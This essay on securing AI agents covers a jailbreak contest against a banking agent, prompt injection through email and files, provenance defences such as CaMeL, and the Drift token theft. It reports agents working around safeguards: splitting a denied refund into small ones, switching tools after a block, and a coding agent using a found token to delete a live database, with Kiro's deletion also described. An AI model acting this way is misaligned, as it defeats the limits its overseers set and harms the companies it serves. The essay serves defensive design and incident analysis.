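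APort runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't. By March 2026, the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 policy decisions. The policy engine had refused 2,419 of the calls, including 173 too malformed to evaluate. Uchibeke compares the easiest of the five levels with the hardest, which carried a $5,000 prize.

| | Level 1, permissive policy | Level 5, strict policy |
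|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls refused by the engine | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(Seven of the successes at level 1 date from before APort had fully connected the engine.)

In the level 1 results, the model gave little protection on its own. It tried to make a transfer in about three quarters of the attempts, and the permissive policy let nearly all of those transfers through.

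The zero at level 5 is harder to interpret because Uchibeke describes the strict policy in two ways. In one passage, the policy gives the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0. It would then block every transfer, so the result would show only that nobody found a way around the engine. In another passage, the policy permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits. The result would then be more impressive, because the attackers faced an agent that could still move money.

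Both levels used the same engine under either description, and the difference between 74.6% and zero comes from what the two policies allowed. The contest doesn't show how often the strict policy would have blocked a legitimate customer, which a bank would want to know before adopting it. Participants chose their own level, couldn't see the policy and mostly tried persuasion. Uchibeke cautions that the results may not apply to more capable attackers.

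### A $400 refund in eight parts

Suppose a customer asks the support agent for a $400 refund for a broken cabinet. The agent requests the refund, and the policy engine denies it and gives a reason so that the agent can explain the decision to the customer. The agent also learns from the reason what the engine would approve. The agent then requests $50 eight times, and the customer gets the full $400 because each request meets the policy.

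An agent can do this without being malicious or under attack, because it is trying to finish its task. Codex was doing so when it switched to a second Windows utility after Sophos' software blocked the first. Uchibeke acknowledges the problem and calls it structuring, the term for splitting a payment to stay below a limit. The published version checks each call separately, and a draft of the next version adds running totals.

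With a running total, the rule might read:

```
ask a person if:  refunds on this order in the past 30 days + amount > 50
```

The engine allows the agent's first $50 transaction. The second would bring the total to $100, so the engine refers it to a person, and the company loses $50 instead of $400.

The company still has to decide which amounts to add up. An agent that reaches the limit on one order might spread the money over eight orders from the same customer, so the company also needs a total for each customer. The agent might also issue store credit, which a refund policy doesn't cover. Tallam attaches the approval to the capability of giving away value, whichever tool the agent uses, so one rule covers refunds, credits and free upgrades. However, a person must then approve every use of that capability, including the $38 for the lamp. To keep small refunds automatic, a company needs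 a combined total across all these tools.

A check against the running total can also fail because of timing. Faramesh supports spending ceilings but updates its records only after an action has run, so if the agent sends eight requests at once, Faramesh may check each one against a total of $0. Fatmi concedes that removing such races entirely would require locking the shared records, which the design avoids. For refunds, the engine could instead reserve the money when it issues the permit and release it if the payment fails.

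Faramesh offers some protection in a different way. Eight identical requests have the same fingerprint, so by default the system runs the action only once. In Fatmi's test, a million duplicate requests led to no repeated executions. But an agent that asked for $50.00, then $49.99, then $49.98 would produce a new fingerprint each time.

Totals also don't help when the harm comes from how actions combine rather than from their sum. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent running on GPT-5.1 behaved unsafely in all ten runs of a scenario where a chain of steps leaked secrets through a software pipeline. Reading a secret and running a pipeline can each be a normal part of a job.

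*Sapien* (2026) handles such cases by writing the policy as a set of permitted sequences. The engine allows a call only if that call and all the calls before it match the start of a permitted sequence. A refund policy might permit the agent to look up an order, refund that order once and then write to the customer. The engine would block a second refund of any amount. The policy can also carry values from one step to the next, so the agent must refund the same order it looked up. Some conditions are hard to write as exact rules, such as whether a complaint is really about damage. Sapien can pass these to a language model, but this brings back the uncertainty that written policies are supposed to remove.

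Checks that consider past events seem to improve compliance with policy. Uchibeke reports that PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues that applies logical rules to a graph of those events, raised agents' compliance from 48% to 93%.

A rule can also depend on what the agent has already done in the session. In one of Tallam's examples, an agent that has read a confidential document can't send anything outside the company until the session ends. This stops the agent from mailing out the document, but it would also have stopped Dana's agent from doing its job, because that agent opened three confidential contracts to check the payment terms and then wrote to three customers.

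### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

Some harmful calls break no rule, even when the policy check has access to the full history. Suppose two customers named Harris have each reported a broken lamp, and an employee tells the support agent to refund the one who wrote this morning. The agent refunds the other Harris instead. That customer's order exists, the amount is $38 and the reason is valid, so any sensible policy would allow the refund.

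Prompt injection can exploit the same gap. A rule that restricts Dana's agent to addresses on file would have stopped it from sending the invoice list to a stranger, but an attacker who is a customer has an address on file. She could hide a request for the other customers' invoices in an email, and the agent would use a permitted tool to send them to a permitted recipient. Through EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, an outsider's email could cause the assistant to leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything.

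None of the three designs claims to solve this. Uchibeke excludes authorized actions that have unintended effects, Fatmi leaves out of scope whether the agent's intent is correct, and Tallam says the architecture doesn't improve an agent's judgement. Their policies describe what the company allows in general, not what Dana wanted this morning. The company could ask her to confirm every message, but then the agent would save her little time.

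### Tracking where data came from

Another line of work tries to keep outside text from influencing the agent's actions at all. Its best-known system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted material.

CaMeL's planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Dana's request, it might look like this:

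```
for invoice in three_largest(overdue_invoices()):
    mails   = search_mail(invoice.customer)
    contact = ask_reader(mails, "Who handles payments?")
    send_mail(contact, reminder(invoice))
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. At the third line, a reading model with no tools extracts a name and address from the emails. The hidden instruction to send the invoice list reaches only this model and can't add a step to the program, which sends three reminders but no list.

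The attacker could still try to corrupt a value. The hidden text might cause the reading model to return the attacker's address as the one that handles payments, and the program would then send a reminder there. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each call, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require Dana's confirmation for an address from an outsider's email but not for one from the finance database.

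The labels also allow a finer rule than the one that ended Dana's session. The reminder contains one customer's invoice, which that customer may read, so the agent can send it even after opening confidential contracts. Only the finance team may read the full list of invoices, so the interpreter would block the agent from mailing it to any customer, even one with an address on file.

This protection reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. Tallam cites results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. One was arguably not an attack, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful injection.

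When *The LLMbda Calculus* repeated the tests, the trade-off looked much worse. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, some injections succeeded. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could control the tools again.

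The reruns included a newer model, MiMo-v2.5, so a company can't assume it would see the same seven-point loss with its own models and policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

Later work extends the idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies groups of agents, where an instruction planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to others. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. This could also help with split refunds, because a plan to refund the same order eight times can be checked as a whole before any money moves. Tallam also wants to check plans in advance but notes that few agent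 frameworks expose them. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

One kind of attack still works against all these systems. Suppose Dana tells her agent to pay the attached invoice, and a fraudster has changed the account number on it. The number comes from an outside document, but so does every genuine account number on a first invoice. Labels correctly record where the number came from, but they can't show whether it is genuine. Four separate systems, including CaMeL, either failed on cases like this or set them aside, and *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that these cases show a limit of the whole approach. The company needs another source for the number, such as a call to the supplier.

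### The five questions in a decision record

Every check leaves a record, even when the call is blocked. The record of a refused attempt to email the invoice list gives security teams a better lead than most, because it shows the specific forbidden action and the rule that blocked it.

How much else an investigator learns depends on the design. Uchibeke's record contains the agent, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the time, but has no separate field for the person who asked. Faramesh's standard form includes the identity the agent acts for, and its log records the exact version of the policy. But the log covers only decisions, so the investigator has to check the payment system to learn whether a permitted refund went through. Tallam's record is the fullest, containing the whole chain of delegation from the user to the last agent, the policy clauses that applied, and a report from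 each control that carried out the decision.

None of the three is designed to keep the text that prompted the action. Faramesh discards prompts and the model's reasoning when it builds the standard form, because they would make identical actions look different. CaMeL's labels could help an investigator trace that text. If Dana's agent wrote to the wrong address, the labels would show which email the address came from, and the investigator could open that email and find the hidden line.

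### A second approver

When rules can't settle whether a call should run, the usual fallback is to have another person or AI model approve it. Amazon, for example, introduced mandatory peer review for production access after a service interruption in December 2025.

People review requests well when the requests are rare and clear. Goel and Tallam both warn that approvers can start approving requests without reading them, as users do when they click "allow", though neither measures this. Suppose the support agent sends a supervisor 400 requests a day and one in a thousand is bad. She would see a bad request about every two and a half days, after roughly a thousand good ones. At two minutes each, the reviews would take more than 13 hours a day, so she couldn't read them all properly.

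The threshold therefore matters as much as the supervisor's diligence. If the company raises it so that only 20 requests a day reach her, she has time to look at the order and the customer's photographs. She also needs to see the running total for the order, including the new request, because eight separate requests for $50 look harmless one at a time but add up to $400.

A reviewing model doesn't get tired, and a company might hope to make up for its mistakes by adding another. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they make the same mistakes, they both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, with r as the correlation between their misses:

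share both miss = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation between misses | Bad actions both miss, out of 1,000 | Of the first reviewer's 100 misses, caught by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 0 |

Two similar models are unlikely to be near the top of this table. They may have learned from much the same text, and two copies of one model share all their training. An attacker can make this worse by choosing wording that fools one model, and if both reviewers read the customer's email, that wording will often fool the other too. A company that tests each reviewer separately would measure a 10% miss rate for each and could wrongly conclude that together they miss 1%. To measure the combined rate, it has to give both reviewers the same bad actions and count how many get past both.

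Making reviewers more independent also causes them to block more legitimate actions. If each reviewer rejects 5% of legitimate actions, two independent reviewers together block almost 10% of them, while two identical ones block only 5%.

The reviewers are less likely to make the same mistakes if they work from different information. One could compare the user's request with the proposed action without seeing any outside documents, much as AlignmentCheck does, so that hidden text in an email can't reach it directly. A written limit on the total fails in a different way. A request based on a false story about a broken cabinet can still pass if the total is within the limit, but even a persuasive story can't get a larger total approved.

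## Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent, August 2025

A policy check on an agent's tool calls doesn't stop someone who steals the agent's credentials and makes the calls from another machine. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. Drift is a product of Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, an online service where they keep customer records and support tickets.

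### From a code repository to support tickets

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' other software. Salesloft published these details in September without explaining how the attackers had entered the GitHub account, as CyberScoop pointed out.

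The attackers stole data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported records of accounts, users, possible sales and support cases. Google's analysts believe the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

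Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure counts companies the attackers could have reached, so fewer may have lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* puts the number of customers impacted in the hundreds.

One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which used Drift on its website. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed timeline:

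| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Attackers use the stolen credential and list the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
| 13 August, 19:33 | They examine how support cases are structured and run a first broad query |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | They count accounts, contacts and users, and look up the limits on automated queries |
| 16 August, 19:28 | They count the support cases |
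| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | They export the text of the cases from a new network address, then delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

The attackers exported Cloudflare's data in three minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare didn't find out about the theft until three days after that.

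### Why the sign-in controls did not help

Multi-factor authentication requires a person to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when signing in. An administrator signs in once to approve an integration like Drift, and after that the software presents its token without anyone entering a code. The attackers presented a credential that Salesforce already accepted, which Cloudflare's timeline describes as having "logged in", although no person signed in.

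The logs therefore showed an approved application querying records, as approved applications normally do. Microsoft (2026) reviewed this theft and several later ones and found that the activity often looked just like legitimate use and did not produce the usual sign-in anomalies.

The key-bound tokens that NIST recommends would have helped, unless the attackers had also found the keys in Drift's cloud systems. Naming both a user and an agent in the token would not have helped, because a stolen copy would still have named Drift.

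### What distinguished the theft

The logs recorded differences between the attackers' activity and Drift's, the clearest being the network addresses it came from. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known list of addresses and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. A company that had enforced this list would have caught the attackers on their first connection, which at Cloudflare came more than four days before the export.

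Less exact rules about where traffic came from would have worked less well. Most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues published were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. But the two addresses in Cloudflare's timeline belonged to AWS and DigitalOcean, another cloud provider, so an alert for Tor would have missed the whole theft at Cloudflare. An alert for unfamiliar cloud providers might have missed the first four days, because Drift also ran on AWS.

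The attackers also used different client software. Programs usually identify themselves to a service with a short text called a user agent string. The attackers' strings included "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and the names of common Python libraries. The first is distinctive, but many harmless scripts use those libraries, so their names are suspicious only when they come from an application that has never sent them before. An attacker can also set the string to any text, including the text Drift normally sends.

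Query volume is the most obvious sign of bulk theft, but it appeared late in the attack on Cloudflare. Most of the early queries either counted records, which returns a single number however many records there are, or looked up the system's structure. Cloudflare believes the attackers looked up the query limits so that they could stay below them. A volume alert might have gone off only during the final export, leaving an analyst about three minutes to act. The type of query was an earlier clue, since a website chat agent has little need to count every user or check its query limits.

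All of these signals require a baseline for Drift, separate from those for the company's other software. They also require records of what an application does after it connects. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) notes that most Salesforce logging was not built to show this.

### Revoking the tokens and tracing the secrets

Salesloft and Salesforce first revoked Drift's access tokens and also its refresh tokens, because a thief with a working refresh token can request another access token. They could do this for every customer at once. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, fixed credentials that a program sends with its requests. Salesloft told these customers to revoke the keys themselves.

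The first revocation also covered too few tokens. Salesloft initially said customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token Drift held as potentially compromised.

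Cloudflare then disconnected the integration by disabling Drift's user account, revoking its client ID and secrets, and removing all Salesloft software, including browser extensions. It also disconnected all other outside services from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials.

In its notice of 20 August, Salesloft had asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have given Drift new tokens. The incident response firm Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing malicious activity after the revocation, but customers who reconnected promptly did so before investigators had cleared Drift.

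Disconnecting Drift was disruptive but technically simple. Its customers lost their website chat until at least 16 September. Salesforce also suspended Salesloft's other integrations as a precaution, so sales teams could not import records or update forecasts until the integrations were restored, which SecurityWeek dates to 7 September. Containment is harder when the agent itself is the intruder, as it was at Hugging Face in July 2026.

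Each company then had to find out which records the attackers had read. Salesforce's monitoring logs can include the text of queries, and customers could ask Salesforce for the queries the attackers had run. At Cloudflare, the main evidence had been in the deleted export job, but investigators reconstructed the theft from other logs. They found that the attackers had taken the text of support cases but no attachments, so they knew to search that text for further secrets.

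Support cases often contain secrets because customers paste logs and keys into them. Cloudflare's staff wrote software that looked for known credential formats and for strings too random to be ordinary words. Google suggested searching for words such as "password" and for "AKIA", which appears at the start of long-term AWS keys. It also recommended TruffleHog, a free program that finds secrets in text. The attackers used TruffleHog too, on 9 August, to test a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. This was three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but it may have come from another Drift customer's data.

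Finally, the companies had to replace the secrets they found. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and, because it had issued them, could replace them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. If a customer had pasted an AWS key into a support ticket, only that customer could cancel it, and Cloudflare first formally notified customers 16 days after the export.

This last step can remain unfinished long after the original tokens have been revoked. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni said in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that revoking the tokens had closed the first path, but that other stolen secrets stay valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, which the news site BleepingComputer traced to data from the Drift theft.

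### One compromised vendor, hundreds of investigations

Salesloft could cancel Drift's tokens centrally, but investigating the theft also required information from Salesforce and the customers. Salesloft knew which customers had connected Drift, and Salesforce had the logs of the queries. Only the customer could determine whether a string in a support ticket opened a test account or its main database, and whom it had to notify.

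The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* reports that Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks each published an account of their losses. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most affected companies searched the stolen data and warned customers whose secrets they found. Those customers then had to check whether anybody had used the secrets. If 700 companies had each warned ten customers, the warnings would have led to 7,000 further investigations.

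The theft also created work for companies that had lost nothing. Sophos used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, but it still replaced all secrets related to Drift and asked its own suppliers whether the theft had affected them (Sophos, 2025). By 3 September, two suppliers had confirmed that it had not, and Sophos was waiting for a third.

### The agent made no decisions

CyberScoop's headline linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which is accurate but easy to misread. Human attackers chose the queries and ran them with their own software. Drift's language model received no malicious prompt and selected no action, and the attack would have worked the same way if the tokens had belonged to a calendar program. The case is evidence about the access that companies delegate to outside software, not about how autonomous agents behave.

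The Salesforce logs would have misled an investigator on two of the usual five questions, who asked and which agent acted. The entries pointed to Drift, but an outsider had made the requests and no agent was involved. The authority was real, because the intruder used access that the company had granted to Drift. The logs were most useful for showing what the intruder did. No content had prompted an agent to act, so an analyst who assumed that the agent had misbehaved could have wasted days looking for such content.

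The fact that Drift is an AI product matters in a more limited way. An agent is useful largely because it can reach many systems, so the company that runs it may hold tokens for all of them.

### Gainsight and the thefts of 2026

In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity through applications from Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their customer relationships. According to FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, the unauthorised access lasted from 23 October to 19 November, more than twice as long as the Drift theft. Salesforce removed the applications from its marketplace and revoked their tokens, TechRepublic reported in *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025). Zendesk, Gong and HubSpot suspended their own connections to Gainsight.

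It is uncertain how many organisations were affected. Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers and then a longer one, according to The Hacker News (2025). Gainsight's chief executive knew of "only a handful" whose data the attackers had affected, while the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have reached hundreds of organisations.

ShinyHunters also claimed that it got into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. If so, a secret that nobody replaced after August led to the second incident. Nudge Security, a vendor, lists "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" among the user agents in the Gainsight case. This fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because Google had published the string in August and anyone could have copied it. Still, a company that had set an alert for the string after Drift had a chance of catching the Gainsight theft.

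In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, disclosed a breach in which attackers again used an AI tool's tokens to get in. The tool was made by a small company, Context.ai. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai wrote in a security bulletin, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that an intruder appeared to have used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

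From there, according to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include keys. The attacker decrypted the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not make them safe, because the stolen keys could still open other systems.

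The companies that used Drift had chosen it as a supplier, but at Vercel one employee's consent was enough to give Context.ai access. A security team that lists only its official suppliers would have had no reason to check Context.ai.

In October 2026, attackers broke into the hosted console where users of OpenCode, a coding tool, store API keys for AI providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that some users faced unauthorized charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode described the attack as large-scale distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. The keys were valuable because they gave access to paid computing, so a spending cap at the provider would have limited the loss.

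### What Salesforce and others changed

In early September 2025, Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting applications that their company had not installed (Salesforce, *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions*, 2025). The change helps against callers who pose as IT support and persuade employees to approve a fake application, but it would not have stopped the Drift theft, because Drift's customers had installed Drift.

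Later rules deal with stolen tokens more directly. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required partners to adopt four controls by 11 May 2026 in any application that more than two customers use:

| Control | How it works | Likely effect on a theft like Drift's |
|---|---|---|
| Proof Key for Code Exchange | Ties the one-time sign-in code to the program that requested it | None, because the attackers stole tokens and not codes |
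| Refresh token rotation | Replaces the refresh token each time the application uses it | The stolen copy fails once the real application renews. If the thief renews first, the real application's next attempt fails, which can alert the vendor |
| 30-day idle limit | Cancels a refresh token after 30 days without use | Little for active connections, but it closes forgotten ones |
| Address allowlist | Rejects renewals from outside the vendor's listed addresses | Stops the thief from renewing elsewhere, though an access token already in hand may work until it expires |

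Once partners have locked the controls, they can't turn them off, and they must report security incidents to Salesforce immediately. Gainsight has adopted single-use refresh tokens with shorter lifespans. Cloudflare now replaces its integration secrets every week, but the attackers needed less than five days there, so they could have finished between two replacements.

A month after Salesforce's deadline, attackers stole tokens from Klue, a market intelligence platform. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), they got in on 11 June 2026 with an old credential from an abandoned prototype and added code to Klue's servers that collected customers' tokens. Klue alerted customers on 13 June but didn't tell them which ones were affected. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026)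 found that the attackers were running automated queries by then. More than a dozen organisations have confirmed they were victims, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*.

It is unclear whether Klue's application had the four controls. Even if it did, attackers who can run code on a vendor's servers may be able to renew tokens from an address on the allowlist. The customer then has to notice unusual activity by the application. In July 2026, Microsoft added alerts for when a connected Salesforce application uses a new network address, opens a new type of record or calls a new part of the Salesforce interface. The network address alert could have flagged the attackers at Cloudflare on 12 August 2025 if the software had already learned which addresses Drift used.

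## Amazon's December 2025 service interruption and the dispute over its cause

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS) went down with no attacker involved, unlike the Salesforce thefts, which all began with an intruder. On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a live system. Amazon responded the same day that the cause was an employee's misconfigured access, not AI.

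### The two accounts

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption after Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the set of servers, settings and data in which a program runs. Rebuilding one is a common way to clear a fault on a test system, but on a live system customers may have no service until the rebuild is finished. The Reuters story carried by The Standard gives the same duration and phrase.

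In its published reply, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls." The user was one of its own engineers. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. In the reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted or whether Kiro deleted anything.

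The two sides disagree about which part of Amazon had a second outage. Several employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, had played a part in it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Public accounts cover only some of the five questions. Kiro acted on an AWS engineer's request, using what Amazon told the newspaper were "broader permissions than expected". Only the newspaper's unnamed sources describe what Kiro did. Neither Amazon's account nor the newspaper's includes the engineer's instruction, or the error messages and documents Kiro read before deleting the environment. Amazon's internal review may contain them.

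### Four possible causes

Cost Explorer went down because the request left room for deletion, the agent chose to delete, a permission allowed it, and no one was there to stop it. Changing any one of these conditions would probably have prevented the outage.

| Possible cause | What the two accounts contain | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Engineers let Kiro carry out certain changes | Name the system to change and rule out deletion |
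| The permission | The engineer's role was broader than expected | Narrow the role, or give the agent a separate one |
| The agent's choice | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Improve the agent and test it on live-system tasks |
| The missing approval | No second person had to agree to the change | Require a review before the change runs |

Amazon and the newspaper's sources can agree on every entry in the middle column and still name different causes. Amazon attributes the interruption to the permission. One senior AWS employee stressed that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which suggests that the causes were the agent's choice and the missing approval.

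Amazon has a good argument for blaming a misconfigured role. The company correctly says that such a role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand. Restricting the role's permissions is therefore the most dependable fix, because if the role can't delete a live environment, neither a careless person nor an agent can use it to do so.

But the argument doesn't show that the agent was irrelevant. Most engineers would hesitate to delete a live billing tool to fix a fault, even if they had permission. To support its statement that AI's involvement was "a coincidence", Amazon would need to compare how often engineers and agents with the same permissions choose a destructive step. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no such comparison.

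The accounts also describe the permissions differently. Amazon says one engineer's role was too broad. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. If so, correcting that engineer's role would leave every other agent with its operator's full rights. This would also depart from AWS's advice to customers about separate agent identities.

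Approval is ambiguous too, because two people could have given it. Kiro asks its user for authorisation before acting, unless the user has configured it otherwise. Separately, the newspaper reported that AWS would normally have required a second engineer's approval. A company-wide setting could prevent a repeat if the first engineer had switched Kiro's requests off, but not if he had read the request and clicked "allow".

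A company can act without settling the dispute over the cause, because review and narrower roles each reduce the risk and their effects multiply. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month and choose a destructive step on a live system in one of every thousand, or ten times. If half of those attempts run under a role that permits deletion, five succeed. A reviewer who stops 80% of them reduces the number to one. Narrower roles that permit only one attempt in ten would also reduce it to one, and both measures together would reduce it to 0.2. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which may be optimistic because an overly broad role might also let its holder skip the review.

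### Peer review and the outages of March 2026

AWS added what it calls numerous safeguards after the December interruption. The reports identify two of them, staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Decoder finds Amazon's explanation hard to reconcile with the fact that the company added the safeguards only after the incidents. The safeguards are consistent with the explanation, because peer review catches human mistakes too. Still, adding them amounts to an admission that the company's procedures had allowed one engineer's mistake to reach customers.

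How much the review helps depends on what the reviewer sees. If a colleague approves an engineer's access at 10:00 and Kiro starts to delete the environment at 10:20, the review came too early to catch the deletion. To prevent it, the colleague would have to be asked to approve the deletion itself, or a policy check would have to block it. Amazon mentions only the review of access in its statement.

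Reviewing individual actions need not take much time if the agent mostly reads. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026), Somarouthu, a developer on the Kiro team, describes an agent that investigates alarms from live systems. One Sunday it produced a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 a.m., and the engineer on call then decided what to do. Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so a company that required approval for everything else would have to review 31 calls in every thousand.

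In early March 2026, outages hit Amazon's shopping site, a separate operation from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the phrase was removed before managers were to meet to discuss it. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

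The wiki case differs from Kiro's because a person made the change, so the agent's permissions were not the problem. Having a human in control didn't help, because the engineer relied on the agent's reading of an incorrect page. The fifth question, what content prompted the action, leads directly to the remedy of correcting the page and showing engineers where advice comes from.

According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, to which its Q tool contributed. It lost 6.3 million orders in another outage on 5 March, after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. The summary doesn't connect the larger loss with AI. This gives Amazon's general argument some support, because a missing approval can cause large losses without an agent.

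Amazon then planned a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with two reviewers for each change, documentation before deployment and automated checks. The company denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The plan and the denial can both be true if the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not it was made with AI tools.

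Amazon continued to use autonomous agents after the interruption and the dispute. In November 2026, Goldberg (2026) reported in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of agents had written every line of a new program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer.

### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, is better documented because both the company and its hosting provider published accounts. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

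The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It looked for another way and found an access token on the developer's machine. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the hosting provider. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to call the volumeDelete function on the storage volume that held the live data, and Railway's interface carried out the call as it would have for an ordinary deployment script.

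All four possible causes are easier to see here than at AWS. The request was harmless, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The permission was far too broad. Railway offers tokens limited to one project and one environment, and a token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the live volume. The agent deleted something it hadn't identified, and the interface didn't require confirmation.

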